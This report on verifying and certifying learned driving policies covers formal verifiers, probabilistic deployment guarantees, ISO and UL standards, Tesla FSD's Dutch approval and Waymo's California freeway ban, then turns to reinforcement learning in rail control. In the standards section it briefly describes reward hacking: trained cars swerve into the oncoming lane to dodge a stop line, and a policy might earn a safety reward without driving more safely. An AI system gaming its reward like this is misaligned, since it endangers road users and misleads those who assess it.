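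The verifier turns the rule into a small state machine that tracks whether the car is complying, combines it with a model of the traffic, and looks for any drive that breaks the rule. The combined model can be enormous. If each vehicle has 100 possible positions and 50 possible speeds, one vehicle has 5,000 states and five vehicles together have about 3 × 10¹⁸.

### Certificates for unlimited time

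Barrier functions, which monitors use at run time, can also help a verifier prove that a policy is safe. Suppose such a function $h$ is at least zero at every permitted start and negative in every collision. If the verifier shows that no single step under the policy can take $h$ from zero or above to below zero, the car never collides, however long it drives.

For the toy network, let $h = v_{\max}(g)^2 - v^2$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{\max}(g)$ is the highest speed from which the network can stop the car within the gap $g$. If the car adjusts its braking continuously, both terms fall by the same amount as it approaches the lorry, so $h$ stays constant. With a gap of 40 metres, a speed of 20 m/s gives $h = 0$, and the car stops in time. At 25 m/s, $h = -225$, which the proof does not cover.

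A Lyapunov certificate proves that the car settles at its target, such as the centre of its lane. It is a function that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and its value falls at every time step.

Either kind of function is hard to find by hand for realistic traffic. Researchers can instead train a second network to act as the certificate and then verify that it meets the conditions. This is harder than most network verification in one respect, because the conditions must hold across the whole region of states, not just near a few examples. The verifier also has to account for the policy and the model of motion. One set of learned certificates in the 2026 competition covers systems with only two to six state variables, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

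### What researchers have verified for driving

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tried to verify highway policies trained with RL. They modelled a car following another in a single lane and derived a rule for which accelerations are safe, even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can at any moment. They used a theorem prover to prove that a car that obeys the rule never hits the one in front, however long the trip. They then used a verifier to check whether each network always obeyed the rule.

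Neither network was proved safe. For the first, the verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour. The researchers then trained a second policy in traffic where cars braked suddenly more often. They limited it to two layers of 16 neurons because the verifier's run time grows exponentially with the size of the network. This policy completed 1,000 test runs behind braking cars without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind braking cars. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a crash only make a crash rate above about 0.3% implausible, so a policy can complete them all and still have unsafe regions.

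The work also exposed faults in the simulator. In its default configuration, the "brake" command lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s could respond by speeding up to 15 m/s. The simulated car also crashed 221 times even when it braked fully, which the proof had ruled out. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps, and using finer steps eliminated them.

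These policies received the positions and speeds of other cars directly. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) studied networks that steer from camera images in CARLA at a constant 20 mph. They trained the networks by imitation, not RL, but verification works the same way for both. Because verification takes more computation as a network grows, they trained small networks to copy a larger one and verified only the small ones.

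At each point on the route, the researchers took one image in clear weather and one from the same position in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

This leaves the verifier with one unknown number, $s$, instead of thousands of pixels. For 133 points on one road, the verifier bounded the steering at every strength in minutes on one graphics processor. It also identified conditions in which a policy trained only in clear weather failed.

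The car had 67 cm to spare on each side of its lane. From this, Ghalan and colleagues calculated that it could tolerate a steering error of 0.84 degrees, assuming an error lasts about 1.85 seconds, a duration they fitted to driving data from their first road. The bound on steering is proved, but the conclusion that the car stays in its lane depends partly on that data. A blend of a clear image and a foggy one may also differ from real light fog.

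| Network | Size | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Correct turn advice in ten kinds of situation | Limit of 116 seconds per question |
| Highway driving, trained with RL | 2 layers of 16 neurons | Never hits the car in front | 1.9 hours, property false |
| Steering from camera images | 5,152 to 101,888 neurons | Limited steering error in fog, at night and in low sun | Minutes for 133 points |
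| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same label after small pixel changes | Limit of 6 hours for 18 questions |

The largest network in the table was checked for one of the narrowest properties, so size alone is a poor guide to progress. Difficulty also depends on the type of network, because vision-language-action models such as *MindDrive* use transformers, whose internal calculations are harder to bound than those of ReLU networks. The 2026 competition included two image-classifying transformers that researchers had cut down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and these label only about 60% of images correctly.

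NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as VGG16 and about 2.5 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. A distilled version with 1% of those parameters would still be more than twice the size of VGG16. A useful proof would also have to cover far more than small pixel changes.

### There is no formula for a pedestrian

A proof also requires someone to define the set of inputs it covers, and faster verifiers would not solve that problem. Engineers can write "pedestrian within 20 metres" as a simple inequality for a planner that receives positions. If the policy receives camera images instead, they need a formula over pixel values that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. Nobody has such a formula, which is why engineers train networks to detect pedestrians.

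*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) links this kind of problem to machine learning in general. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software into its code, but the specification of a machine learning system lies in the data and the learning process, where an assessor cannot simply read it.

A common workaround is to consider every image whose pixels differ slightly from those of one labelled image. Such a set is easy to define but covers very little. In one competition benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set large enough to include the same scene at night would also include images that no camera could produce. They also tried a formula for fog. Its images resembled the simulator's fog reasonably well but changed the network's steering far more than the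 simulator's did, so the team abandoned the formula.

Another workaround is to put an image generator in front of the network. One benchmark uses a generator that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, then draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The engineer can then state the property as a limit, in metres, on the difference between the given distance and the estimate. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it does not apply to an overturned lorry if the generator cannot draw one.

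A developer can also verify only the planner, as Prebet and colleagues did, and gather separate evidence about perception. This is the most practical option for a car with separate modules, but it cannot be used for a single network that maps images directly to steering.

### Guarantees about probability

If a proof for every input is out of reach, a developer can try to limit the probability of failure instead. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that bound the chance of an unsafe action within a set of inputs, or that estimate risk by sampling whole drives. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, go a step further and turn such evidence into a decision about whether to use a trained policy. Their method has three stages:

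1. It runs the policy in simulation under stresses such as sensor noise and delay, and concentrates on conditions near the border between success and failure.
2. A separate network uses the results to predict the policy's risk, $\hat{p}$. The method adds a safety margin $q$, based on how badly this network underestimated the risk of 500 other policies.
3. If $\hat{p} + q$ is at most 0.05, the decision is to deploy the policy. If $\hat{p}$ alone is above 0.05, the decision is to reject it. In between, a conventional controller takes over.

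For example, with a margin of 0.02, the method would deploy a policy if its predicted risk is 0.03, fall back if it is 0.04 and reject the policy if it is 0.06.

Jang and colleagues call a policy unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of operating scenarios. They prove that

$$\Pr(\text{deployed and unsafe}) \le 0.10.$$

This limit is a percentage of all the policies the method assesses, not just those it approves. If it approved 40% of them, a quarter of the approved ones could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. In the experiments, only 4.4% of deployed policies were unsafe.

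The guarantee assumes that a new policy comes from the same source as the 500 used to set the margin. A developer who trains many policies and submits the best-looking one breaks that assumption. The guarantee also assumes that operating conditions match a "deployment contract", which states how often each condition occurs. In the experiments, the contract was 70% normal and 30% stress conditions. When actual conditions differed from it by 10%, the share of unsafe deployments rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With a 30% difference, the share reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%.

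Jang and colleagues built the method for industrial processes and tested it on simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant. They say it should not replace certification in regulated sectors such as aviation. Applying it to cars would require a much stricter threshold, since a car that crashed on 5% of its drives would be unusable. At a threshold of one failure in a million scenarios, the rule of three implies about three million scenarios without a failure for each safe policy used in calibration, or up to 1.5 billion for all 500. The search for failures also works with only about five to ten stress variables, and a busy junction has many more. A driverless car would also need a fallback, either a second system that can drive or a reliable way to stop safely in traffic.

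## What do standards and vehicle authorities ask of a learned driving policy?

Carmakers follow engineering standards, which set out how to develop a car and argue for its safety, and they must meet regulations to sell it. Vehicle authorities do not require a mathematical proof that a driving policy is safe. Most of the standards and regulations are designed for systems whose behaviour people specify in advance. Learned policies do not fit them well, as Tesla found when it tried to bring Full Self-Driving (FSD) to Europe.

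### Four engineering standards

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers harm caused by faults, such as a failed sensor or a software bug that releases the brakes. Engineers grade each hazard on three scales: severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4), which is how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and controllability (C1 to C3), which is how hard it is for people to avoid the harm. Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table of grades, with a total of 7 giving ASIL A and 10 giving ASIL D, the strictest. A fault that steers the car into oncoming traffic might score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If a supervising driver could usually correct the steering, controllability would fall to 2 and the grade to ASIL C. A driverless car has no supervising driver, so its controllability score would stay at 3.

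The engineers then write safety requirements and trace each one to a part of the design, the code and the tests. This works well for the computer that runs a policy but badly for the policy itself, because no particular weights in the network correspond to "give way to cyclists". The standard also recommends measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, but the code that runs a network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition. A single camera image can exercise nearly all of it, even if the network cannot recognise a cyclist. A policy can also pull out in front of a lorry without any malfunction, because its reward penalised crashes too lightly.

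A reward is not a substitute for written requirements, because it only penalizes behavior that a requirement would forbid. In the Tartu simulations, for example, a car lost points for running a red light.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs without a fault in the system, including harm from foreseeable misuse by the driver. Reward hacking falls under this standard, since the Tartu cars that swung into the oncoming lane to avoid a stop line were working as trained. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera, and sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They make the known hazardous scenarios safer and search for unknown ones, which is harder. An engineer can often predict from a hand-written planner's rules where it will struggle, but usually discovers a reward-trained policy's odd behavior only by watching it drive.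 Retraining can also introduce new odd behavior, so engineers need to recheck scenarios that were safe in the previous version.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to machine learning in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Much of its guidance concerns data, for example whether a dataset represents the conditions in which the car will drive. A developer who trains by imitation can check this by examining the recordings. In RL the policy generates its own training data, which changes as the policy learns, so an assessor would have to ask the same questions about the simulator, the reward and the choice of training scenes.

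UL 4600, an American standard written mainly by Philip Koopman and first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it sets no pass mark. A reward-trained policy fits this approach most easily, because the developer can choose whatever evidence suits the policy, such as the reward's break-even crash rate or a log of the monitor's overrides. However, competent assessors may disagree about whether the resulting argument is good enough.

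All four standards allow changes after release, mainly through new versions that the developer assesses before shipping. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 include field monitoring, which can prompt a new version. UL 4600 goes further and requires the developer to show that later changes to learned behaviour do not compromise safety. A car that updates its own weights after release would have no easy way to keep its evidence valid under these standards.

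### Who gives permission

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Public authorities grant permission to sell or operate a car, and their procedures differ.

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance. It limits, for example, how sharply a system may corner and when it may change lanes without a command from the driver. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that the rules already allow systems that steer while the driver's hands are on the wheel, and hands-free systems on motorways.

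In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, which covers cars that drive themselves. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries have six months to object once the UN notifies them, so the regulation could not take effect before late December 2026. The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially for small production runs.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA can later investigate those vehicles and order a recall, and some states require a permit for driverless cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an authorisation scheme in which a car must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The government must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 it said it planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.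 China's industry ministry approves vehicle models before sale. In December 2025 it gave conditional approval to the first two Level 3 models, which drive themselves in limited conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

| Route | Official permission first? | Main evidence | Attention to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes | Company audit, documents, simulation, track and road tests | No method prescribed |
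| UN regulation on automated driving | Yes | Safety case, company audit, tests, monitoring in service | No method prescribed |
| EU exemption for new technology | Yes, then an EU vote | Proof of safety equal to the existing rules | The maker must explain why the technology does not fit |
| US federal rules | No | The maker's own certification | None beforehand |
| California driverless permit | Yes | The operator's application and record | No method prescribed |
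| Britain's 2024 Act | Yes, once in force | Safe and legal driving, a company that takes responsibility | No method prescribed |
| China | Yes | Company audit, simulation, track and road tests | No method prescribed |

Authorities thus judge mainly how a car behaves and how its maker manages safety. An auditor may ask how the company trained the network, but no route in the table treats RL differently from imitation. As a result, the rules do not become obsolete whenever training methods change, but a policy can be approved without anyone outside the company having examined the reward it was trained on.

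### Why Tesla needed exemptions

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. The system is Level 2, so the driver remains responsible. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately.

Two RDW officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, gave two reasons why end-to-end systems may not meet Regulation 171. Engineers cannot always hold such a system to specific numerical limits, and traditional tests assume that a car will do the same thing each time. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's published evidence for the exemption, makes a similar argument. It describes the driving path as the result of "continuous probabilistic optimization", which it calls incompatible with deterministic rules. Tesla asked for five exemptions:

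- to start manoeuvres on motorways without asking for hands on the wheel;
- to do the same on other roads;
- to start manoeuvres even if the car has just warned the driver to pay attention;
- to corner harder than the regulation allows;
- in some cases, to exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to match traffic.

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law lets an authority grant such exemptions if the maker explains the incompatibility, shows at least equivalent safety, and supplies test results to prove it.

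The claim of incompatibility is only partly about learning. A hand-written planner that changed lanes by itself while the driver's hands were off the wheel would also need the first two exemptions. A simple monitor could also cap how hard the car corners, whatever the network proposes. Tesla has since tightened a limit of this kind. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the approved system originally let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the detected limit, and that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut this to 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, the highest setting fell from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

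### What Tesla's collision figures show

Tesla's largest study covers 1.9 billion miles that customers in North America drove with FSD between January and October 2025. It compares the rate of major collisions, such as those that set off an airbag, with the rate for manually driven Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and similar features.

| Major collisions per million miles | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
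|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local access roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

FSD customers used the system disproportionately on highways, where crashes are rarest. With all roads combined, FSD's crash rate is 61% lower than that of manual driving in North America. Applying FSD's crash rate on each of the four road types to the manual drivers' mix of roads reduces the gap to 48%.

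It shrinks to 14% when FSD is compared with manually driven Teslas in Europe, on the European mix of roads. The difference is statistically significant on arterial and collector roads but not on highways or local roads. The comparison may understate FSD's performance, because FSD drove on more dangerous American roads. It may also overstate it, because Tesla had no comparable European collision data to show whether FSD would do as well there.

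Tesla calls the results observational associations, not causal estimates, and acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, so if they tend to drive manually in heavy rain or through roadworks, the comparison will favour FSD. Tesla also restricted the FSD group to cars with its latest hardware but describes no such restriction for the manual group, so some of the difference could come from the cars. Every FSD figure also measures the network together with a person who can overrule it.

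The evidence on attention has a similar weakness. In North America, 2.5% of FSD's lane changes came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. Tesla presents this as a sign that drivers were attentive, but it amounts to about 13 million of 513 million lane changes. The figures also come from the North American monitoring system, and RDW says that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable.

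### What the European tests add

Tesla's European mileage comes from its engineering fleet. The company gives two totals, 793,000 miles in its summary and 993,940 in the detailed breakdown, and reports no collision "due to FSD" performance in either. By the rule of three, 793,000 miles without such a collision shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 265,000 miles. Using the larger total lowers that limit to about one per 332,000 miles.

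Manually driven Teslas in Europe have a major collision about once every 3.5 million miles. At that rate, a car would have an 80% chance of driving 793,000 miles without one, so the clean result is very weak evidence on whether FSD is safer. It puts an upper limit on FSD's collision rate of about 13 times the manual rate. Trained safety drivers supervised the tests, and Tesla decided which collisions counted as the system's fault. Tesla's test drivers also drove about 1.95 million miles by hand in Europe to collect training data, also without a collision.

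Tesla's fixed-route tests give more information about the policy itself. With safety drivers supervising, FSD repeatedly drove difficult routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. It had not trained on any of these routes. Tesla counted each junction, crossing or similar feature as a test, and FSD failed if the driver had to intervene. It passed 99% of about 233,000 tests, and Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical.

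That pass rate is less impressive when failures are counted per kilometre. FSD failed 2,267 tests over 611 drives totalling about 23,000 km, or about one test every 10 km. There may have been fewer interventions than failures, since one intervention at a junction with traffic lights might count as two failed tests. The routes were also deliberately hard. Even so, a car that needed help this often could not drive alone. FSD did worst at obeying basic rules, failing 7% of tests at stop signs and 7% of those that required it to keep out of a bus lane.

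Tesla supported the speed exemption with 708 samples of European driving in which the car exceeded the detected limit near other traffic. In 98% of the 680 faster samples, it drove no faster than the median vehicle around it. This shows that FSD keeps pace with traffic, as one would expect of a network trained on human driving, but not that the traffic was moving at a safe speed.

### What RDW checked

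According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff spent more than 3,000 hours on their own tests, including over 1,000 runs on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. Its data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW compared test cars using FSD in Europe with recent European Teslas without it, which avoids relying on data from American roads. The European data covered 1.8 million km (about 1.1 million miles), so the comparison would have had little power to detect a difference in serious crashes.

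Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe the process as several layers of evidence. Assessors audit the company's safety management, review its safety concept, check its simulation tools, and test the car on a track. They then give the car something like a driving exam on public roads. Using several layers is reasonable for a system that may not behave exactly the same way each time, because the decision doesn't have to depend on any one of them. The steps Gouweleeuw and Mostert list do not include a separate review of how the network was trained.

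Outsiders cannot check most of this work because RDW withholds information that Tesla considers commercially sensitive. In April, RDW said publicly that strict driver monitoring made FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems, but by June it said only that FSD was "at least as safe", which is all that Article 39 requires. Both claims rest on driver monitoring rather than on how well the policy drives.

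RDW has asked Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with the system had driven about 24 million km "without any relevant incidents". If that means no major collisions with FSD engaged, it is much stronger evidence than the original tests. The rate of major collisions would then be below about one per 5 million miles, better than the European figure for manual driving. But RDW does not define a relevant incident or make clear whether FSD was driving for all of that distance.

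### The objections

In June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had sent Dutch and Swedish officials safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. Tesla compared FSD crashes that set off airbags with a US rate that included much milder crashes, and compared new Teslas with the average American vehicle, which is far older. The Article 39 evidence avoids the worst of these mismatches by comparing Teslas with Teslas. RDW told Reuters that it does not rely on "marketing claims or external statistics". The Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament the same, according to the record of its lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026).

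*Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) is a letter to the European Commission from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety campaign group. It argues that research has found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents more crashes than the emergency braking and lane-keeping features already required. It cites two open NHTSA investigations into FSD, one into whether the system detects when glare or dirt degrades its cameras and one into traffic violations such as running red lights. It also cites a finding by US crash investigators that drivers' over-reliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

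Over-reliance is the most serious of these concerns because the approval depends heavily on the driver. A test of a few hours with a trained driver cannot show how attentive an ordinary owner will be after six months in which the car rarely made a mistake. ETSC asked RDW how it had assessed this, and has separately urged national ministers to get answers from someone other than the manufacturer.

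Traficom views FSD positively overall and says that it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. It has doubts about takeover, because a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first find it, possibly while it is turning, and may have little time to do so on an icy Finnish road. Traficom also notes that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it was not trained for.

ETSC's complaint about procedure is hard to dismiss. Under Article 40, if the Commission authorises an exemption, it must start changing the regulations to accommodate the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same freedoms. A closed committee's decision about one company's car would therefore set policy for the whole industry. ETSC wants a public debate first, and says that Britain and Japan have asked for a pause in work on expanding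 the UN rules for driver assistance.

### The EU has yet to decide

Approval across the EU requires the votes of 55% of member states, which is 15 of the 27, representing 65% of the population. Loupia (2026) reports in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* that the committee did not vote in October, when the subject had 25 minutes on the agenda. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says that a vote is possible on 15 December. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before any EU-wide approval. That title is the system's new European name, which Tesla adopted after regulators objected to "Full Self-Driving".

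Individual countries can recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for an EU vote. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nearly a dozen had done so by late November. These decisions add political support but not necessarily new evidence. For example, The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* says that Slovenia relied on RDW's certificate and did not run its own tests of the car.

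### Did RL train the European version?

It is not publicly known whether the software RDW approved was trained with RL. Tesla's release notes mention an "upgraded" RL stage for version 14.3.4, but Dutch customers first received version 14.2.2.5, according to Basenor's *Tesla Quietly Adds FSD V14.2.2.5 in Europe via 2026.3.6 Update*, and later 14.2.2.6. Tesla apparently had an RL stage before that upgrade, so the European version may well have been trained with it. However, RDW says that European and American software differ, and Tesla's Article 39 evidence describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving.

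How Tesla trained the car may not have mattered to RDW's decision, because a car that handles a roundabout badly fails the test however it was trained. The training method matters more for deciding what to examine. An assessor who knew that Tesla had added a reward for "proactive safety", as the later notes describe, could look for ways the car might earn that reward without driving more safely. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that software updates require a fresh look at the exemptions, so a move to version 14.3 would be a natural time to ask about training.

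### When California took a permission back

Authorities can restrict driverless cars after approving them, even those of the company with the best safety record. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police cars slow all the traffic behind them.

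The DMV acted partly because Waymo cars had entered construction zones in May, and the problem came back after the company made corrections and accepted restrictions. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November order led to Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets after the order.

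Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything at the Burlingame site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A crash rate would therefore not have counted these failures. Waymo's favorable injury figures also exclude freeways, so they could not have shown whether its cars were safe there.

Neither the DMV nor Waymo has publicly linked the incidents to RL, and a car can mishandle a construction zone for many reasons, including a fault in perception or an outdated map. The DMV did not need to know the cause to restrict the permit. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. After the failed correction in May, a promise that the next version has learned to handle them better is unlikely to be enough.

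## Why is reinforcement learning rarer still in train control?

Reinforcement learning (RL) has less to improve in train control than in road driving because the rules for movement leave a train driver with far fewer decisions than a motorist. A train may move only with a movement authority, which is permission from the signalling system or a dispatcher to run as far as a stated point, whereas a motorist may drive down a road unless a sign, a red light or a police officer forbids it. Filip (2022), in *Synergies between road and rail transport*, calls this the fundamental difference between road and rail safety. European rail standards also advise against machine learning in safety functions.

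### How a railway keeps trains apart

An interlocking controls the signals and points in an area (points are the movable rails that switch trains between tracks). Before it lets a train proceed, it checks that the route is free, that the points are locked in place and that no other train has a conflicting route. Interlockings have to meet SIL 4, the strictest safety level, according to *Railway interlocking goes digital*, an interview from Thales, which supplies them.

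Automatic train protection (ATP) supervises each train. It compares the train's speed with the highest speed from which the train could still stop within its authority. If $d$ is the distance left and $b$ is the braking rate, that speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2bd}.$$

For a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s², the speed limit is 95 km/h with 500 metres left to stop and 43 km/h with 100 metres left. Real systems add margins for slippery rails and slow brakes. If the train goes too fast, ATP applies the brakes. It does the same job as a safety monitor in a car, but it gets its limit from the signalling system instead of working it out from camera images.

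Automatic train operation (ATO) takes over the driver's work of accelerating and braking, under ATP's supervision. An international standard, IEC 62290, sorts trains into five grades of automation (GoA):

| Grade | Who or what drives | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver |
| GoA 1 | Driver, supervised by ATP | Driver |
| GoA 2 | ATO, supervised by ATP | Driver, who checks that ATO is working |
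| GoA 3 | ATO | Attendant, who may close the doors, for example |
| GoA 4 | ATO, including in emergencies | None needed |

### Driverless metros without machine learning

Kobe in Japan and Lille in France have had fully automatic lines since the 1980s. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF, the French rail safety authority, explains that nobody has simply copied them elsewhere because an automatic metro needs special communication equipment on the track as well as on the train. Its software follows rules that people wrote, so engineers can argue for its safety by showing that the rules are complete and that the code carries them out correctly.

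Designers can write complete rules for a metro because it runs in a closed environment, where they can anticipate nearly every hazard. The approach also works outside cities if the line is isolated enough. Filip's examples of GoA 4 include Rio Tinto's mining railway in Western Australia.

Open track has level crossings, trespassers, animals and fallen trees. Developers of autonomous trains also want to use existing lines without altering them, so the train may have to read lineside signals with a camera. A line with the European Train Control System (ETCS), a standard form of ATP, can send the authority to the train electronically, so the train doesn't need to read signals. But ETCS will not detect a tree on the rails. Machine learning is therefore used in train control mainly to detect obstacles and read signals, and RL is not the usual way to train a network for those tasks.

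### Saving energy under train protection

Speed control is the easiest place to try RL, because ATP is there to keep a bad decision from causing a collision. The state could be the train's position, its speed and the time left before it is due. The actions are to accelerate, hold speed, coast or brake, and the reward penalizes energy use and lateness.

Suppose that a 200-tonne train starts three kilometres from the next station and accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s². With a top speed of 90 km/h, it arrives in 145 seconds and uses 17.4 kWh to reach that speed. With a top speed of 72 km/h, it takes 170 seconds and uses 11.1 kWh. If the timetable allows the extra 25 seconds, the slower run saves 36% of that energy. This calculation ignores air resistance, hills and any energy recovered in braking, all of which change the best speed from place to place.

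*Artificial intelligence in railways* (De Donato, Tang and colleagues, 2023) lists energy-efficient driving among the uses of RL that researchers have explored. In a 2014 experiment, Yin, Chen and Li compared an RL controller with one built from expert rules, using data from the Yizhuang line of the Beijing Subway. The RL controller used less energy, but both controllers ran only in simulation.

Expert rules are also a fairly weak baseline for judging RL. A train cannot steer, and its operator knows the gradients, the speed limits and roughly how much the train weighs. Conventional optimisation can use these to calculate a good speed profile, and engineers can inspect the calculation. RL would have to beat that method to justify its use, perhaps on lines where the load and the timetable keep changing. It would also need to learn not to rely on automatic train protection (ATP), since a train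 that ATP keeps braking will be late and uncomfortable.

### Rearranging traffic after a delay

When a train runs late, dispatchers decide which trains should wait. Suppose a slow train is ready to enter a stretch of line where trains can't overtake, and it needs ten minutes to get through. A late express will arrive in three minutes and needs only five minutes for the same stretch.

If the slow train goes first, the express gets stuck behind it and loses two minutes. If the express goes first, the slow train loses three. With 400 passengers on the express and 100 on the slow train, the total delay is 800 passenger-minutes if the slow train goes first and 300 if the express does, so the slow train should wait. But if waiting makes the slow train miss its turn at the next junction and lose six more minutes, the delay from holding it rises to 900 passenger-minutes, and it should go first.

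RL is meant for problems like this one, in which a decision's main downside may appear later and elsewhere. De Donato and colleagues report growing research on RL for scheduling and traffic management, but describe the wider use of AI in this area as "still in its infancy".

The best-known public test is Flatland, a simplified railway simulator developed with the Swiss railway SBB. Contestants guide many trains across a grid of tracks and try to get them all to their destinations quickly, while some trains break down at random. The best entries in the 2020 competition came from operations research, the older mathematics of planning and scheduling, although the organisers had hoped to encourage multi-agent RL, in which each train is a learner. The winning program planned the trains' paths one after another, so that each avoided those already planned, and then kept replanning small groups of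 trains to improve the result.

The comparison was fair to RL in that contestants could practise in a simulator as much as they liked. It probably made both methods look better than they would on a real railway, where trains differ in length and weight, crews' shifts end and passengers want to make connections. A planner that searches afresh after every breakdown also has more time in train control than it would in a car, because a dispatcher can often wait several seconds for an answer, while a car needs one immediately.

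Deutsche Bahn and the AI company InstaDeep have also studied RL for traffic management in simulation. AI4REALNET, a European research project that began in 2023, uses Flatland for its railway work and aims to support the people who run railways, power grids and air traffic control. None of these projects lets a reward-trained policy dispatch real trains by itself.

*Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, 2022) also proposes that a first AI scheduler should advise human staff. It would suggest how to route trains around a breakdown and give reasons that a signaller could check. The interlocking would still block any unsafe route, but it would allow a safe route that was inefficient. A train sent the wrong way across a junction can take a long time to get back, holding up others meanwhile. The interlocking makes experiments with RL scheduling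 acceptably safe, but a railway still needs evidence that the policy would reduce delays.

### Driving decisions that affect safety

On open track, a driverless train has to detect obstacles a long way ahead. At 160 km/h, a train that reacts in two seconds and brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs 1.5 kilometres to stop. A car with the same speed and reaction time, braking at 8 m/s², would need about 210 metres. At 1.5 kilometres, a person half a metre wide is little more than one pixel across in a 4,000-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree view. A lens with a 6-degree view raises that to about 13 pixels, if no bend or hill blocks the view.

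Once a train has detected a person on the track, it usually has to brake, since it cannot swerve. It also does not have to negotiate with other drivers about who goes first. This may be the main technical reason RL has attracted less interest for trains than for cars. Self-play and simulated near-misses teach a policy how to respond to other road users, which is a small part of a train driver's job. Recognising a person in an image is a task for supervised learning, which trains a model on images that people have labelled.

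The danger of a recognition error depends on which classes the detector confuses. Boucault and colleagues imagine a detector that sorts what is ahead of a train into six classes: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock and smoke. The train brakes for the four solid obstacles, but for smoke it accelerates to the highest permitted speed to get away from a possible fire. The train therefore still brakes if the detector mistakes a person for a tree, but speeds up if it mistakes a person for smoke. A detector that makes hundreds of the first kind of error could be safer than one that makes a few of the second, and its overall accuracy would not reveal this.

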